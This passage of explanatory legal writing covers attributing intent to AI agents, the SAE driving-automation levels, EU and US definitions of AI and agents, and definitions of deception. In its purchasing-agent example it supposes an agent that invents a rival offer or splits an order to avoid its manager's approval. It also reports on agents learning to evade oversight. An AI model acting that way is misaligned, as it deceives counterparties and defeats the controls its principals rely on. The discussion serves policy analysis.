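Gervais and Nay's approach gives the best result for the seller's claim. The seller lost $40,000 because of a false statement made on the buyer's behalf, and had no access to anyone's test records. The buyer chose to use the agent and kept the savings. For a criminal charge, evidence about what particular people knew matters much more, and Mukherjee and Chang's method is a better way to find it.

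### Would the humans escape blame?

One objection to all three proposals is that if a court finds that the AI agent intended the lie, its developer and user can reply that they did not intend it. Tesco similarly blamed its branch manager.

Gervais and Nay reply that the agent's conduct is a way to reach the humans responsible, not a replacement for them. An employee's deliberate lie does not free the employer from a civil claim. They think it is more dangerous to treat an AI system's behaviour as legally irrelevant, because then everyone involved can blame the system's autonomy. Mukherjee and Chang similarly distinguish their legal fiction from legal personhood for AI. Courts use the fiction to look past the system to human choices, whereas personhood could shield the humans who made them.

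People and companies can already escape criminal liability without courts attributing intent to software. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Mukherjee and Chang report that prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, which had designed and run the test. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. That charge had some basis, since federal investigators had blamed the crash on the driver's failure to watch the road.

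The reply works only if a court can reach a human or a company. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that corporations, Hindu idols and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom courts can find, question and replace. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that role. Gervais and Nay themselves note that the law of several US states lets an AI system run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company's agent lied to the seller, a court could attribute the lie to the company, but there might be no one to question and no money to pay the $40,000. Borrowed intent cannot solve that problem, so legislators would have to require each agent to have a named person or a solvent company behind it before it starts to negotiate.

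## Levels of driving automation: an engineering standard that became law

Many new cars can steer themselves and keep their distance from the car ahead, and some taxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Police, insurers and regulators need to know when the person in a car is still driving it. Many of them start from J3016, a standard that the engineering association SAE International first published in 2014. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5.

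The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), advises against calling a car "autonomous". Some people use the word only for level 5 and others for every level, while some US states have defined it to mean roughly level 3 and above. Lawyers also use "autonomy" to mean self-government, but even the most advanced cars follow algorithms and their users' commands. The standard instead defines automation functionally, by which parts of driving the system performs and which parts it leaves to a person.

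### How the levels work

The definition relies on three terms:

- The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there and signalling. It leaves out decisions about where and when to travel.
- The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions that the maker designed a feature for, such as motorways in good weather or the streets of one city.
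- The *fallback* is the response when the system fails or is about to leave those conditions. Either a person resumes driving, or somebody or something brings the car to a safe stop.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
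| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car may offer level 1 cruise control, level 2 motorway assistance and level 4 parking.

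General Motors' Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, is a level 2 driver assistance system, as Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explains in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). It is at least level 2 because it steers and controls speed at the same time. It is no higher because it does not respond to everything on the road, and the driver may have to take over without warning if, for instance, something falls off a truck ahead. Taking your hands off the wheel does not change the level. The driver still has to watch the road, so a camera checks the driver's face.

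A typical robotaxi also watches the road and responds to it, so it is at least level 3. If a sensor fails, it pulls over and stops without needing a person to take over, which makes it level 4. It only works in the area its maker designed it for, so it is not level 5.

Remote staff complicate the classification. Wendling describes a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If a person in the control centre tells the car what to do and it carries out the manoeuvre itself, the car is level 4. It is level 3 if that person steers it past with a joystick, even though a passenger might notice no difference.

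### A criterion without a test

J3016 supplies a criterion but no test, in the terms that Bernat, Culver and Gert used for death. SAE International states that no set of tests can conclusively identify a feature's level. The maker assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and poor performance does not automatically change that level. A level 5 feature remains level 5 even if it encounters a road it cannot handle. A person who falls asleep while a level 3 system is driving still counts as the one who is ready to take over.

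Level 2 and level 4 systems differ in whether the maker expects somebody to be watching. An observer could not tell them apart from the driving alone, because a good level 2 system and a level 4 system might both drive for an hour without a mistake. An official who relies on the level is therefore relying on the maker's account of its own product, much as the Dutch classification of embryo models relies on what researchers say they are trying to make.

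A system's level is also a poor guide to how advanced or safe it is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car that handles mixed traffic in bad weather needs far more advanced technology. The standard therefore treats the levels as unranked categories, though numbering them from 0 to 5 makes this easy to forget.

### Permits and crash reports

California requires companies to get a permit before testing vehicles at levels 3 to 5 on public roads, and its regulations cite J3016. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in its test cars in San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the rules did not apply because a person had to monitor the cars constantly, as with Tesla's Autopilot. A week later the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

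The current edition of J3016 rejects Uber's argument. If a maker intends a feature to be level 4, the feature is level 4 even during testing, including when a test driver has to supervise it. Classifying a feature still requires knowing what its maker intends.

The levels also determine who must report crashes. Since 2021 an order from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required reports of certain crashes involving level 2 systems or "automated driving systems", its term for levels 3 to 5. The order covers more kinds of crash for the higher levels. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, an amendment that took effect in June 2025 eased some of these duties but kept the order's basic structure.

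A maker therefore has good reasons to call a capable system level 2. A level 2 system needs no California testing permit, its maker has fewer crashes to report, and the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In late 2020 Tesla told California officials that its city-driving feature was level 2, while it sold the package containing that feature as "Full Self-Driving". The level may well have been correct, since drivers did have to supervise the system, but the company was free to describe the system more modestly to regulators than to customers.

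Wendling argues that the industry polices false claims. A maker that promises level 3 and delivers level 2 risks serious liability, and its competitors are likely to expose it. This gives makers a good reason not to choose too high a level, but does little to stop them from choosing one that is too low.

### What drivers believe

Many people overestimate how automated the cars on sale are. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) cites research from before the first level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed that many brands already sold self-driving cars. That figure is evidence of confusion about the technology, but it doesn't measure how people behave at the wheel.

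The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, tested the effect of product names in a survey published in 2019. It asked more than 2,000 drivers about five level 2 systems, telling them only the names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others, including Super Cruise, the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving. Some respondents had probably heard of Autopilot, so their answers probably reflected its reputation as well as its name.

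A modest name or a driver-facing camera may not be enough to prevent misuse. In 2022 the institute published a survey of about 600 regular users of three level 2 systems. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. These drivers had chosen their own cars, so the survey cannot separate the effect of a system from the kind of person who buys it.

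The boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters most for safety, because a level 2 driver has to watch the road and a level 3 user does not. The boundary is also hard to explain. Kim and colleagues cite an attempt to find clearer names for the levels. In that attempt, "no driving automation" and "full driving automation" worked well enough, but no ideal name emerged for levels 2, 3 or 4. Some suppliers now advertise "level 2+" systems. Wendling insists that no such level exists, because a person either has to supervise the car or does not.

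Drivers may never learn which level they are using. Under the standard, makers should explain a feature's limits through means such as the owner's manual. But Kim and colleagues examined manuals for six level 2 systems and found that the makers used their own product names and left out the levels.

Specialists get confused too. One of the SAE magazine editors who interviewed Wendling asked whether a driver using Super Cruise was the "fallback-ready user", a term that applies only at level 3. The standard excludes features such as lane-keeping assistance because they intervene only briefly, but Kim and colleagues themselves put lane-keeping assistance at level 1. They seem to have meant a system that steers continuously.

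### Tesla's product names

J3016 lets manufacturers use proprietary names, so a company can classify a system correctly and still give it a misleading name. Disputes about Tesla's names have therefore depended on advertising and consumer protection laws.

In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" was misleading. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department instead gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and in February 2026 it announced that it would not suspend the licences because the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving".

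European regulators got a bigger change from Tesla. In October 2026 the company renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports that the change also covers Britain. Tesla changed the name to help secure approval for the system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). European regulators had more leverage because Tesla needed their permission before it could sell the product widely. In the United States, the system is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

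A Florida case shows that a car's level of automation does not settle who pays for a crash. In 2019 a driver using Autopilot reached for a dropped phone, and his Tesla hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so he was supposed to be watching the road. In August 2025 a federal jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

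### The British self-driving test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a *self-driving test* instead of the SAE levels. A vehicle passes if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously and if it can do so legally and safely enough. J3016 avoids the word "autonomous", but the act gives it a checkable meaning. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

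The government decides whether a vehicle passes and authorises it. It has to set safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Authorisation then determines who is responsible:

- A company, usually the maker, answers for how the vehicle drives itself.
- If the vehicle may need a person to take over, that person is the *user-in-charge*. They cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives itself, but they must take over when it asks and gives them enough time.
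- If no such person is needed, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

Super Cruise would not pass the British test, because its driver has to monitor the road. A level 3 system for traffic jams could pass, but only if it drives well enough. Under J3016 the maker's intention is enough for level 3, but in Britain the maker also has to show that the vehicle can drive as intended.

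"Safely enough" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and applying it will take expert judgement and a lot of evidence. That effort is easier to justify here than it was for deprivation of liberty, because officials can examine a feature once and authorise thousands of identical vehicles. They will still depend heavily on the manufacturer's data.

Makers still have an incentive to choose a low classification under the test. A maker can avoid authorisation by telling drivers to watch the road, which leaves the drivers responsible. But the act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the test works.

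### The defence of the standard

J3016's defenders can answer most of these criticisms by pointing to its purpose. The document describes its levels as "technical rather than legal" and imposes no requirements. It warns against calling a feature unsafe because it fails to meet the definition of a particular level. Wendling told her interviewers that the standard is a convention for engineers and that people needed its vocabulary even to argue about it. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats it as something that helped the field learn. Proposals for levels of autonomy in AI agents have copied its general form.

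This is a fair answer to the complaint that the standard is a poor safety test, but a less convincing one to complaints about its use in law. The document lists "answering questions of scope" in laws and regulations among its purposes, and says it should be useful in law, the media and public discussion. Legislators were therefore invited to use it, even if the levels were not expected to decide who was at fault.

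The levels work reasonably well for setting the scope of reporting requirements. NHTSA needed to specify which crashes should be reported, and sorting systems by whether a person must watch the road was a sensible way to do it. The levels are a poor criterion for deciding whether a system needs a permit, because the company that wants to avoid the permit chooses the system's level.

Kim and colleagues suggest describing a system's capabilities separately from its user's responsibilities, and replacing the level numbers with phrases such as "assisted driving" and "supervised automation". Their evidence is one workshop with seven experts, so it cannot show that drivers would understand those phrases better. They admit that designing a clearly better scheme is difficult.

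The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still the latest. Work on replacing its international counterpart began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards body. The British catalogue entry, published by BSI under the same title (2021), lists the 2021 text as current but under review.

American regulators have meanwhile begun to consider measuring how vehicles drive. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. A rulemaking notice on the Office of Management and Budget's website describes a plan to assess automated driving systems with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". NHTSA would start by asking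 the public how to do this, so it has yet to choose the tests.

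## Autonomy and agency in the legal definitions of AI

A law on artificial intelligence has to specify which software it covers, although computer scientists do not agree on what intelligence is. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a functional definition, based on what a system does and not on whether it thinks. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which the EU's executive approved in draft in February 2025 and adopted in July, divide the definition into seven elements:

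- *Machine-based*: the system runs on hardware and software. Even a biological computer counts.
- *Varying levels of autonomy*: it can work with some independence from people.
- *Possible adaptiveness*: it may go on learning after its release, but it does not have to, so this element excludes nothing.
- *Explicit or implicit objectives*: developers wrote its goals into it, or an observer can deduce them from its behaviour.
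- *Inference*: it "infers" from its input how to generate outputs.
- *Outputs*: these include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.
- *Influence*: the outputs can affect a physical or virtual environment, such as a robot arm or a flow of data.

The autonomy requirement excludes very little. The Commission rules out only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs someone to type in data still counts as autonomous if it then produces an output that nobody specified exactly.

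### A spreadsheet, a thermostat and an agent

On that reasoning, a spreadsheet that adds up a column of figures might count as autonomous, because the user enters the numbers and the software works out the total. The Commission nevertheless excludes ordinary spreadsheets. They follow fixed instructions and do not learn, reason or model anything, so they do not infer.

A basic thermostat turns on the heating when a room drops below 19 degrees. It can run all winter without anyone touching it, so it is more independent than a chatbot that waits for each question. It also has an objective and changes its physical environment. But a person wrote its only rule, so it does not infer when to turn the heating on. A thermostat that learned from data when the residents were usually at home would probably be an AI system, even if it heated the house in much the same way.

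An AI agent built on a large language model easily meets the EU's legal definition of AI, because its developers trained the model on data. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents satisfy every element of the definition.

Whether a system "infers" therefore mostly determines whether it counts as AI, but the Commission does not apply this criterion consistently. It counts early medical expert systems as AI, although human experts supplied their rules. It excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions, because the program applies predefined rules. Yet it lists search methods among the techniques that enable inference. It also excludes a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's, because its performance is so basic, even if it technically uses machine learning. In some cases,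 the Commission treats long-established use as a sign that a program only does basic data processing. These exclusions probably match most people's sense of what AI is, but they depend on how sophisticated or new a program is, as well as on whether it infers.

The line can also separate programs that do the same job. Suppose one employer ranks job applicants with a points table that a manager wrote, and another uses a model trained on past hiring decisions. The second employer's software is a high-risk AI system, while the first employer's is outside the act, though both may treat the same applicant unfairly. As with embryo models, the law classifies software partly by how people made it. The reason for doing so is better here, because anyone can read a points table, but it is hard to work out what raises an applicant's score in a trained model.

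Lawyers at Linklaters, writing in Conventus Law's *EU*, complain that the guidelines leave "plenty of grey" but doubt that this matters much. The act's heaviest duties fall on a few uses, and those uses will often need technology that is clearly AI. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the act.

### How "agent" became "AI system"

The history of the EU's definition of an AI system helps explain why it refers to autonomy. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and examined more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. It traces most official definitions back to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's 2019 work drew on a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who describe an *agent* as something that perceives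 its environment and acts on it. The OECD's experts used "AI system" and "intelligent agent" to mean the same thing. The EU's definition therefore descends from a definition of an agent, which helps explain why today's agents meet it.

The OECD also wanted to cover programs that leave the final action to a person, such as one that calculates a credit score for a bank employee who then decides whether to grant the loan. The 2019 framework allowed a human to be the part of the system that acts, and later texts tended to describe such programs as AI with a low level of autonomy. The phrase "varying levels" therefore keeps these programs within the definition.

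The American standards agency NIST adapted its definition from the OECD's. The OECD then revised its own text partly to align it with the EU's draft law, and the final act moved closer to the OECD's wording. Because the drafters were largely copying each other, agreement among these documents is weak evidence that they found the right features. The definitions also serve different purposes. The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition, whereas the EU uses similar words to decide who has legal duties.

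### What the AI Act requires of agents

The AI Act does not define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that people use the term for different kinds of software and that the act's existing categories cover them. Nannini and colleagues think the omission was deliberate, because a definition tied to one type of software would need constant updating.

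The duties then depend on what an agent does and whom it affects. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories of use and show that agents with similar designs can face very different rules. A customer-service agent mainly has to disclose that it is AI and comply with data protection law. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, so from December 2027 its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) will have to meet much stricter requirements, including for human oversight. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a full list of the agent's external actions, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

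Autonomy matters more elsewhere in the act. Regulators can consider a general-purpose model's autonomy and its access to tools when deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk", a label that brings extra duties for its developer. Providers must also consider a system's autonomy when they plan how people will oversee it.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or buy things. They add that an agent should disclose whom it is acting for, but Article 50 does not mention this and the guidelines are not binding, so a court might not enforce it.

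A provider often cannot know in advance whether its agent will interact with a person or another program. Under the Commission's approach, the provider instructs the agent to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The duty does not cover exchanges between two AI systems whose outputs are not meant to reach anyone.

### Software that makes contracts

American law defined software agents much earlier and for a narrower purpose. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission, which also drafted the act on brain death. Forty-nine states have adopted it. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that somebody uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review. Its example is an online bookshop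 whose computer takes and confirms an order.

Contract law traditionally looks for agreement between two parties, so a court might have asked who at the bookshop had agreed to the sale. The act makes that question unnecessary. Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction*, one state's version of the rule, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. The act's drafters called the software a tool with no "independent volition" and concluded that the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results.

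They also expected that AI might one day let such programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. The definition should be easy to extend because it depends on whether a person reviewed the transaction, which a court can establish as readily for a language model as for a 1999 web shop. It resolves few other questions, since ordinary contract law still determines the terms of the deal and most of the consequences of a software mistake, which were the difficulty in *Quoine*.

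### Weapons that select their own targets

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, also defines autonomy by the absence of a human step, but it specifies the step. A weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A missile that steers itself to a target chosen by a person is only semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance. A ship's defensive gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself is autonomous, even if its software is decades old and a sailor can switch it off.

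The definition is based on the decision that worries people most, the choice of whom or what to attack, and does not require intelligence or learning. A weapon is not unlawful just because it meets the definition. The directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

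An official can check from a weapon's design whether it can select targets, but it is harder to say how much the operator has decided. Someone who orders a drone to attack any tank in a valley has chosen a type of target and an area, but not a particular tank. The directive does not define "appropriate" as a fixed amount of control, so it combines a fairly clear rule about which weapons are autonomous with a loose standard for how people may use them.

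### Grading agents by what the user does

Some researchers prefer a scale to a single threshold, as SAE International did for cars. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role left to the user:

1. As an *operator*, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
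3. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an *approver*, the user steps in only when the agent needs permission or gets stuck.
5. As an *observer*, the user can watch the agent and stop it but has no other part in the work.

This approach separates autonomy from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every payment, or let a mediocre one spend money freely. An outsider can also check whether the software asks for approval. But the autonomy level describes the software's design, so a user who approves everything without reading it still counts as an approver.

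*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) provides some evidence that people's judgments of causation depend on who made which decision. About 160 people in Britain and the United States read a story in which an AI system obtains money by hacking bank accounts, and rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average rating was 82 for the user and 62 for the AI. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's rating fell to 51 and the AI's rose to 80. The ratings hardly changed in a third version, where the AI also chose the goal.

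These reactions to a fictional story do not determine who is legally liable. They suggest a weakness in grading agents by approval alone, because a user who approves a final price may not know how the agent obtained it.

### One purchasing agent

Suppose an office manager tells an AI agent to buy 20 chairs for no more than $4,000. The agent compares suppliers, negotiates by email with a salesperson and orders the chairs for $3,600. The manager can watch its progress and stop it, but the agent pays without asking for approval.

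The table applies each civilian definition to this agent and to two variations. In the first, the manager has to review and confirm the order. In the second, a simple script replaces the agent. The script checks three suppliers' websites and orders from the cheapest, following rules that a programmer wrote.

| Definition | The agent as described | The manager confirms the order | A fixed script places the order |
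|---|---|---|---|
| AI system under the EU act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty to disclose that it is AI, under Article 50 | Yes, to the salesperson | Yes, to the salesperson | No |
| Electronic agent in US contract law | Yes | Probably not for the order itself | Yes |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang's levels | Level 5, observer | Level 4, approver | Not designed for this |

The manager's confirmation doesn't affect whether the software meets the EU definition, which depends on how the software works out what to do. The American definition depends on human review, so it covers the script as well as the agent. Neither definition is mistaken, because the two laws have different purposes. A supplier who has shipped 20 chairs needs to know that the buyer is bound, whatever kind of program sent the order, whereas a regulator worried about unpredictable software has little reason to examine a script with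 three rules.

In Europe, the agent's status as an AI system would have few consequences, because buying office furniture is not a high-risk use. Its provider would mainly have to make sure the salesperson knew they were writing to an AI and, under the Commission's guidelines, which company it was buying for. In the United States, the company would normally have to pay for the chairs even though none of its employees had seen the order. The fifth level has no legal effect because it comes from a research proposal, but an insurer or the company could use it to decide that an agent should need approval before spending money.

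### Regulate the reasoning or the permissions?

These definitions mostly avoid describing a mind, but other official texts describe AI agents in mental terms. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven official, academic and industry texts on agents and criticised all of them. Guidance from the Australian state of New South Wales describes agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". A European Commission report describes them as making "judgment calls".

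Osmond and Jego object that a language model only predicts the next piece of text. It becomes an agent when developers put it in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a database query, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is finished. What the agent can do depends on which tools and access the developer gives it. Osmond and Jego want regulators to concentrate on these choices, because an inspector can audit a list of permissions but not a "judgement call".

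They make the same complaint about learning. Most deployed agents run on a model that no longer changes. An agent seems to remember because software stores notes from earlier tasks and feeds them back to the model. A regulator who thinks the agent is constantly learning might demand that an unchanged model be certified repeatedly, while neglecting the notes and the rules for retrieving them.

This is good practical advice because the manager's company can keep its agent from spending more than $4,000 by setting a limit at the bank, without any theory of what the agent is thinking. Nannini and colleagues similarly want controls on an agent's access to be outside the language model, where the model's output cannot override them.

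But permissions show only what an agent can do, not what it will do. A purchasing agent could use the same access to email and the company's account to negotiate honestly or to invent a rival offer. If payments over $2,000 required the manager's approval, it could split the order in two to avoid asking. An audit of its permissions would find nothing wrong in any of these cases. More capable agents can find more ways to use the same access, so permissions are likely to become a weaker guide to behavior as agents improve.

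Nannini and colleagues identify two further problems that a list of an agent's permissions would not reveal. The agent's behaviour may drift during use, for example as its memory fills up, until it no longer matches what its provider assessed. Training by trial and error may also teach an agent to evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements. Regulators therefore have to test agents' behaviour as well as inspect their permissions.

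Testers can assess a system's behaviour without claiming that it is conscious. "Plans" can mean that a system breaks a goal into steps and changes them when one fails, which a tester can observe. Osmond and Jego's proposed definition describes an agent as "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions", so it uses such words too. Their warning applies best to phrases like "weighs tradeoffs" when nobody has specified what a tester should look for.

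They also criticise the AI Act for treating autonomy as a matter of degree, when adding the loop creates a different kind of system. They are right that the loop matters more than the sophistication of the model. An old model that can edit a company's database may do more damage than an advanced one that only writes text. But it still matters whether an agent needs permission for every action, only for large payments or for nothing. A law could use the loop to decide which systems count as agents and the required approvals to decide how strictly to regulate them.

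### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by declaration. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and a Utah law of 2024 bars government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising personhood in AI. All three laws took effect in the year they passed. The Idaho and North Dakota laws also cover animals and features of the environment, and Utah's list includes bodies of water, plants and the weather. Campaigners elsewhere had been seeking legal rights for rivers and animals.

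A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons without having minds, so legislatures can write these laws on AI personhood without deciding whether AI has a mind. Officials don't have to test a system's abilities either, and no discovery about AI would change the result unless the legislature changed the law.

These laws have changed very little so far, because no state treated AI as a person before they passed. They would not affect the order for 20 chairs, since the law already treated the electronic agent as a tool and the company as the buyer. Their main effect is on future cases, since a court in Utah could not decide by itself that an AI system may own money or sue.

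These laws also leave open who is responsible when an agent causes harm. A person or company using the agent can be liable under the ordinary rules on contracts and negligence. But these laws do not settle who is responsible when an AI system runs a limited liability company with no human in charge.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers, and would make their human owners or developers liable for harm the systems cause. It would also declare all AI systems "nonsentient". Passing a law cannot make a system incapable of feeling, and the rules on property, management and liability would work without the declaration.

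## Deception: defining it with and without intent

An AI purchasing agent that makes up a rival offer may have the same permissions as an honest one, so a legislature that wants to ban this behavior has to define deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

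Requiring intent excludes innocent misunderstandings. For example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Requiring that the deceiver disbelieve the claim excludes honest mistakes, such as passing on a wrong date. Many philosophers would say that the speakers in both cases mislead people without deceiving them.

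A check for false statements would miss some deception, because people can also deceive through actions or through true statements that imply something false. For example, someone can pack a bag to make a thief think the house will be empty. When Bill Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", the present tense left open whether there had been one earlier.

The definition is hard to apply to AI because it requires an intention and a belief, and people disagree about whether software has either. A legislature can drop these requirements or define them by behaviour. Consumer law dropped them long before chatbots existed.

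### The reasonable consumer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, set out its test in a 1983 policy statement. A company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets two conditions:

- It is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company aims an advertisement at a particular group, such as people with a terminal illness, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
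- It is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled. The test depends on what the audience is likely to believe rather than what the speaker believes, so it works equally well whether a person or a chatbot wrote the claim, and the company is responsible either way.

This is an outward test, like the one in *DPP v Smith*. But it protects people who rely on appearances, as contract law does, and it usually leads only to an order to stop. Intent still has a minor role. If the FTC has evidence that a seller meant to imply a claim, it presumes the claim was material. Some fines also depend on whether the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking a rule.

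The test's weak point is that somebody has to decide what reasonable consumers expect. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. According to *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026), the FTC reasons that companies market their models as helpful, so consumers expect the most accurate answers possible. On this reasoning, a developer that steers a model towards another objective without telling users is likely deceiving them. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the warning extends to companies that alter outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states.

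Fentonmiller objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that it conflicts with Supreme Court rulings on free speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The missing evidence is a serious problem even if one accepts the 1983 test. The FTC could survey users to find out what they expect of a chatbot, and many may expect developers to steer a model away from some answers.

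### Purpose, effect and harm in the EU ban

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative and deceptive AI since February 2025. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) summarises the ban as covering systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The wording of Article 5 is more complicated and refers to purpose twice.

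The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies to AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The system must use them "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also be led to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

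For the distortion of behaviour, an effect is enough, without proof of purpose. The act's preamble adds that the company need not have intended the harm. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply, because a model may pick up a deceptive technique in training that nobody planned. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices extend the ban to systems that learn such techniques from their data or from human feedback. This makes sense as policy, since the most worrying techniques may be ones nobody designed, but it gives "purposefully" little effect, and a court might read the word more strictly.

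The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower than the FTC's test. A false claim that persuades someone to buy a $30 cable can be deceptive under American consumer law, but it would not breach Article 5. Other EU laws cover ordinary misleading sales claims. The narrower scope suits a prohibition that carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

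The act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, so scientists may build deceptive systems to study them. Starace and colleagues want to regulate that work with four levels of safeguards, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The level would depend on how much harm the system could do if someone misused it, regardless of the researchers' motives.

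### Three definitions from AI research

Researchers need a definition of deception they can test, but many work without one. Starace and colleagues cite a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition.

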